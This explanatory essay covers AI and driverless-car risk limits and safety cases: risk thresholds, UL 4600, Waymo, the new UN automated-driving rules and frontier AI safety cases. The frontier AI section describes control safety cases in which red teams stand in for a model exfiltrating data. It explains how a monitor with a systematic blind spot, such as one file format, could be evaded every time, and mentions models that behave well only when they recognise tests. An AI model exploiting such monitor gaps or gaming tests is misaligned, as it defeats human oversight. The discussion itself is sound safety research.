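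A company that writes down its risk limit in advance has less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A numerical limit also lets it compare the risks of biological and computer attacks in the same units, but gives it a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different experts about different stages of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single expert controls the final figure.

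The company must also decide which risks each limit covers. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards, including explosive debris and toxic gas, to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together, which allows about the same total risk. An AI company with separate limits for biological attacks, computer attacks and loss of control over a model would need to add up the limits to know how much total risk it was accepting.

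Researchers have since developed more detailed risk models and numerical tiers, but developers still usually rely on capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% on the criterion of stating its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. That framework referred to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" without specifying how severe or how likely those risks were.

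### Whether AI has a human baseline

A driverless car replaces a human driver who would also have had crashes. A chatbot that explains a disease to a patient may replace a doctor, a website or no advice at all, and researchers can at least compare the results. But a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon doesn't replace a human activity that already causes an accepted number of deaths. A positive risk balance is impossible for that harm considered alone, because the model can only leave the risk unchanged or increase it.

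For such harms, developers can measure marginal risk, which is the difference in risk between the world with the model and the world without it. Koessler and colleagues insist on measuring it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also say it is unclear whether the world without the model should include competitors' models. If every company assumes that a rival will soon release something just as dangerous, each can conclude that its own release adds almost no risk.

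The baseline can also drift. Suppose companies accept any model that raises the risk of an attack by no more than 5% over the models already available. After 20 releases, each within the limit, the risk could be more than 2.6 times its original level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to slowly boiling a frog. Comparing every release with the risk at a fixed date would prevent the drift, although the estimate would get harder to make as the world changed in other ways.

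Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a safety standard, even where AI takes over human work. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways, so it should meet the same risk limits as other safety-critical technology. They are right that matching people's average accuracy doesn't make a system safe, since its errors may be more dangerous or may all happen at once. But deaths can be compared even if computers and people make different mistakes, and the comparison remains useful for cars because the alternative is a human driver.

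### Who bears the risk and who sets the limit

Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. Eighty crashes a year that kill one person each and an 8% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people have the same expected number of deaths, but a society may reasonably fear the attack more. Existing rules provide little guidance on how much more. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so a limit copied from another industry could vary by a factor of up to 100,000, depending on the source.

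The developers who choose these limits also profit from releasing the models. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that companies have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions, particularly for military AI. They say companies have used fears of an arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

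Developers have practical reasons for setting the limits themselves. They know the most about what their models can do and how people use them. Regulators haven't set a numerical limit, and a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes one down. Some people also argue that an AI developer, like an electricity supplier, can't foresee every use of its product or take responsibility for all of them. Koessler and colleagues consider this a valid concern, but answer that regulators can specify which harms count, starting with large-scale disasters for which no other company is responsible.

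These reasons justify having developers provide most of the evidence, and perhaps set temporary limits, but they don't justify leaving the final choice to them. Developers also lack some of the information needed to make that choice, because governments hold the intelligence about who might attempt an attack. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, but regard regulators as the most legitimate people to define them.

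Government involvement wouldn't guarantee a carefully reasoned limit. Khlaaf and Myers West attribute most American safety thresholds to broad democratic deliberation, but Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators they examined appeared to have copied their numbers from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. A national regulator also answers only to its own public. British voters can replace a government that accepts too many pedestrian deaths on British roads, but an attack planned with an American AI model could kill people in any country.

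## How evidence is combined in a safety case and checked after release

Once somebody has set a limit on risk, the developer has to show that its system stays within it. Proofs, simulations, track tests and road miles each provide only part of the evidence, so the developer needs a safety case, a written argument that combines them. Regulators of self-driving cars are making the safety case the main thing they examine, and AI companies have begun to experiment with safety cases.

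### A safety case for one city

A safety case begins with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The developer splits this claim into smaller ones and argues that they together establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and most also depend on assumptions, which the developer relies on without proving.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, on dry streets with a 30 mph limit. It claims the taxis will have fewer than 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Each taxi has trained driving software, which should avoid nearly all crashes, and a separate emergency brake, which should stop the car if the software fails to detect something in its path.

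| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency brake program orders a full stop whenever the radar reports an object within 15 metres | Mathematical proof | The radar reports the object |
| The car can stop from 30 mph within 15 metres | Track tests, in which it needed 14.2 metres | City streets have as much grip as the track |
| In the listed types of scenario, the taxis have at most 0.1 serious crashes per million miles | Simulation | The simulated car and road users behave like real ones |
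| The list matches the city's traffic | 200,000 miles driven with a safety driver | The safety drivers used the streets that the taxis will use |

Now suppose a few streets in the old town have smooth stone paving. The brakes slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second on the track, but on the stone they slow it by only 4, so it needs almost 24 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 19 mph even though the emergency brake acts at once.

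The proof is still correct and the track measurements are still accurate, but together they no longer show that the car stops in time. The simulation doesn't reveal the problem, because its engineers took their figure for road grip from the same track tests. The safety drivers would notice it only if they had to brake hard on one of those streets.

The company also has almost no statistical evidence that serious crashes outside the listed scenarios will be rare enough. The listed scenarios account for half the limit, which leaves 0.1 serious crashes per million miles for everything else. By the rule of three, 200,000 miles without a serious crash rule out only rates above 15 per million, which is 150 times that allowance. The company can admit this in the safety case and start with twenty taxis, so that a mistake harms few people while the taxis add more miles.

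### UL 4600 and Waymo's release decisions

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Much of it lists hazards, conditions and common mistakes, and the developer has to deal with the relevant ones and justify leaving others out. The taxi company might have thought of its stone streets if it had been asked about road surfaces. Somebody independent of the development team also has to assess the case. The standard doesn't specify a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate.

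Under the standard, developers should keep checking their claims after release, using safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing it is a sign that a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the taxi company claims that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. In 2,000 encounters, it should expect no more than two violations on average. Six or more would occur less than 2% of the time if the claim were true, so six would be a sensible threshold. The company would find out about the defect long before it appeared in the crash figures, as long as it counted the encounters as well as the violations.

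Waymo's researchers described the company's method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The main claim in the safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's design, its behaviour in traffic and the daily running of the service. Reviewers then check whether the argument would justify the conclusion if all the evidence were sound, and whether each piece of evidence is sound. In the taxi example, the track tests would pass the second check, but the first should lead reviewers to ask what the tests imply about other streets.

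*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025) explains how to apply this to each new software release. Reviewers judge a release against several criteria, including its predicted collision risk, its performance in collision-avoidance tests and its compliance with traffic rules. Judging each criterion separately is sensible, because reviewers could otherwise overlook that a release with a low predicted crash rate often passes stopped school buses illegally.

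Neither paper contains the full evidence for a particular release, so outsiders can criticise Waymo's reasoning but can't check whether the company applied it well. Waymo approved the release that introduced its school-bus fault, which shows why the checks have to continue on the road. Any review will miss some faults, so that approval doesn't discredit the method.

### The UN rules and when they take effect

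On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that signal a human to take over at its limits.

Two sets of rules exist because countries belong to two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it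 into national law.

Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), they have six months to object from 30 July 2026, when the Secretary-General sent them the text. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said the regulation would take effect much sooner, in roughly one month.

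The Global Technical Regulation has no equivalent date for drivers or manufacturers. The forum's members established it in June. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides not to adopt it must explain why in writing.

### What manufacturers have to show

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of international vehicle rule-making, reports the remarks.

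A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and control changes, including changes by suppliers. It must cover the whole life of the driving system, and auditors have to examine it. A good system makes it more likely that somebody will ask about stone paving, but it doesn't measure how well the car brakes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the United States, complained that the January draft did not specify how often audits should happen or clearly state what qualifications auditors need.

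The manufacturer then tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and presents the results in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. It must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to define that driver, as long as they explain their choice.

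The January draft also said that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The wording covers only collisions that the system causes, not all collisions, but no amount of testing could show that a car will never cause one.

Under Regulation No. 185, a government approval authority reviews the safety case before the manufacturer can sell the car. The assessor may also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggested in a proposal for the guidance that assessors could choose these tests after reading the safety case's claims. They could then test a weak assumption, for example by asking the taxi company to brake on worn stone. The January draft left such tests up to each country.

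Much of the detail is still unsettled. The drafters planned to submit the guidance in September 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for authority to amend both sets of rules in at least two further rounds. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as the beginning of a framework but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

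### Simulator credibility and military accreditation

Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence only if they can show that the simulator is credible. A proposed amendment from June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope and identify the limitations of every simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and the programs that work with it. Under the proposed guidance on confirmatory tests, assessors should likewise stay within what a toolchain can represent. If the taxi company stated that its simulator covered only dry asphalt, nobody could use the results as evidence about stone streets. An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, included an annex on judging virtual toolchains.

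This resembles the Pentagon's practice of accrediting a simulation for one stated use. In both systems, the organisation responsible for the simulation gathers the evidence and someone else decides whether to accept it.

The military procedure is stricter about tolerable error, since the test agency has to set a limit before it sees the results. The Alliance complained that the January draft had no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. GlobalAutoRegs describes a later workshop on letting simulations replace physical tests in other vehicle rules, where participants still had to settle the levels of credibility, the safety margins and the qualifications of the authorities.

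The Alliance also objected to having to document the qualifications of individual simulation staff, and argued that assessors should check whether the simulator's output is reliable. That is the better test where real results exist. For a crash so rare that nobody has recorded one, assessors can check little of the output, so it matters who built the model and how.

### Reporting after release and software that learns

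Manufacturers must keep monitoring their cars and report what goes wrong. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on critical and other significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Cars also need a data recorder, and the June amendment would require it to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

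Choosing which events to report is hard. The draft's thresholds included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance pointed out that the injury threshold could cover somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and the tow threshold could cover a car that can't drive because of a minor sensor fault. But a threshold based only on serious damage would miss most school-bus violations, because they don't cause any.

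Consumer Reports also wants American regulators to collect mileage, which would close the gap that IIHS criticised.

The forum had already issued guidance in June 2024 on software that changes by learning. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the recommendation that updates from AI must not significantly modify certified functions unless the certification process resumes. A manufacturer can therefore retrain a network in its laboratory and submit the new version. A car that kept learning on the road would drift from the approved version and need recertification once the difference became significant.

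It is hard to decide which changes are significant. With hand-written software, an engineer can start by checking which lines changed. Retraining may alter every weight in a network while leaving its code untouched, so engineers can judge the size of the change only by testing how the car behaves.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models write safety cases too, either voluntarily or because regulators require them. They drew on safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and discussed what would have to happen before safety cases could seriously inform decisions about AI. They argued for the approach but did not test it.

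A taxi company can divide its claim by types of traffic, but a general-purpose model has no such list. Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested dividing the argument by the reason a catastrophe won't happen, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The last column here gives one way in which each argument could fail:

| Type of argument | What the developer claims | How it could fail |
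|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe | Users get more out of the model than the testers did |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model if it tried | The model finds an action that the safeguards overlook |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | The advisers make the same mistakes as the system |

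Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with others to develop the first two into detailed templates. In *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) set out an argument that a model can't give dangerous help with computer attacks. The developer describes how an attack might happen, chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and tests whether the model can do them. If the model fails, the developer argues that it couldn't help with the attack either. This argument works only if the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would and the chosen tasks are no harder than the real steps.

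*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Tomek Korbak and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case for a model that a company uses internally and that might try to smuggle out data. A red team replaces the model's normal behaviour with the most damaging behaviour it can produce, and the company measures how often its safeguards fail. The company then has to argue that the red team brought out the model's full ability to do damage, that the safeguards will work as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

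Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attempts, and a model needs to get three past it. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, the model gets all three through once in 1,000 tries. But if the monitor always overlooks data hidden in a certain file format, a model that discovers this can succeed every time. Engineers also assume independence when they multiply the failure rates of two programs or two sensors.

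These templates show that such an argument can be written in an orderly way, but they are not evidence that any existing model is safe. Anthropic's risk reports come closer because they concern real models. In a pilot report published in October 2025, the company concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models carrying out sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. It based this on tests that found no consistent dangerous goals, on limits to what the models could do unnoticed, and on its monitoring. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Anthropic had invited the review and supplied most of the evidence.

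OpenAI discussed safety cases for training runs in a September 2026 statement. A safety case at this stage is useful because a model can do damage before its release, for example if it gets out of a test environment. It is also harder to write, because the developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The case has to rest on forecasts of the model's abilities, the isolation of the computers and someone's ability to stop the run in time.

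### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He found that they treated it as paperwork, left more than 40% of the listed hazards open, and missed the danger that led to the fire.

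In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the safety-case approach itself has a weakness, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

Clymer and colleagues propose to do both, by having reviewers read the safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. In the taxi example, a second team would look for a street where the car can't stop within 15 metres. The proposal directly addresses Leveson's point, but only if the second team has enough time and data, and the company doesn't punish it for finding dangers. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them risk cases.

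A regulator that relied on test results instead of safety cases would still face the problem, because a company can also choose tests that its product will pass. With a written argument, critics can at least see which assumptions to attack. They are much more likely to notice the stone streets if the safety case states that "city streets have as much grip as the track" than if they have only a folder of track results.

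### Assessors without independence

The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to check the work properly before supporting it. An assessor can be formally separate from the developer and still depend on it for money, information or future work.

The UN draft required an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who work separately from the developers. It argues that outsiders would need access to trade secrets, that too few people are qualified, and that nobody has settled who is liable if a reviewer approves an unsafe car. It also says that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft.

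American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator mostly investigates after the cars are on the road. Consumer Reports fears that if the United States simply added a safety case to this system, the company that wrote the case would also be the only one to judge it before release. Consumer Reports therefore wants the regulator or independent experts to assess the case.

Internal reviewers know the system best and should probably find most of the technical errors, but they are less well placed to decide that their employer must delay a product. External review is still possible despite the Alliance's worry about secrecy, since the Alliance proposes confidentiality agreements for government reviewers and independent assessors. The shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle, and regulators will have to pay to train more.

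AI companies face the same choice, and legislators have started to address it. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires independent audits. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor needs access to a company's records to check whether it followed its own safety policy. Checking whether the policy keeps the risk low enough also requires people who can repeat the tests and challenge the assumptions, as METR did when it disputed parts of Anthropic's argument.

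### Systems that change faster than their safety case

A safety case describes one version of a system. If a review takes three months and the developer releases new software every two months, the developer will replace each version before its review ends. The Alliance warns that heavy documentation requirements could also slow improvements, including those that make cars safer.

Developers can reduce the work by recording which claims depend on which parts of the system. If the taxi company changes only the screen that shows passengers their route, it doesn't have to repeat its braking tests. This works less well when parts interact, as they did in Waymo's school-bus fault.

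After retraining a neural network, developers have to repeat every test. Computers can do much of this overnight, but people still have to reconsider the assumptions, because a new language model might get the same score as the old one while recognising more of the tests as tests. But the proof about the taxi's emergency brake remains valid after the driving software changes, as long as nobody alters the brake program. This is a good reason to keep critical safeguards separate from the learned components.

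Clymer and colleagues recommend that authorities monitor safety cases continuously and withdraw approval quickly if the evidence changes. A taxi company can take its cars off the road within hours, and an AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But a company can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, so the safety case for that release has to remain convincing for as long as anyone might use them.
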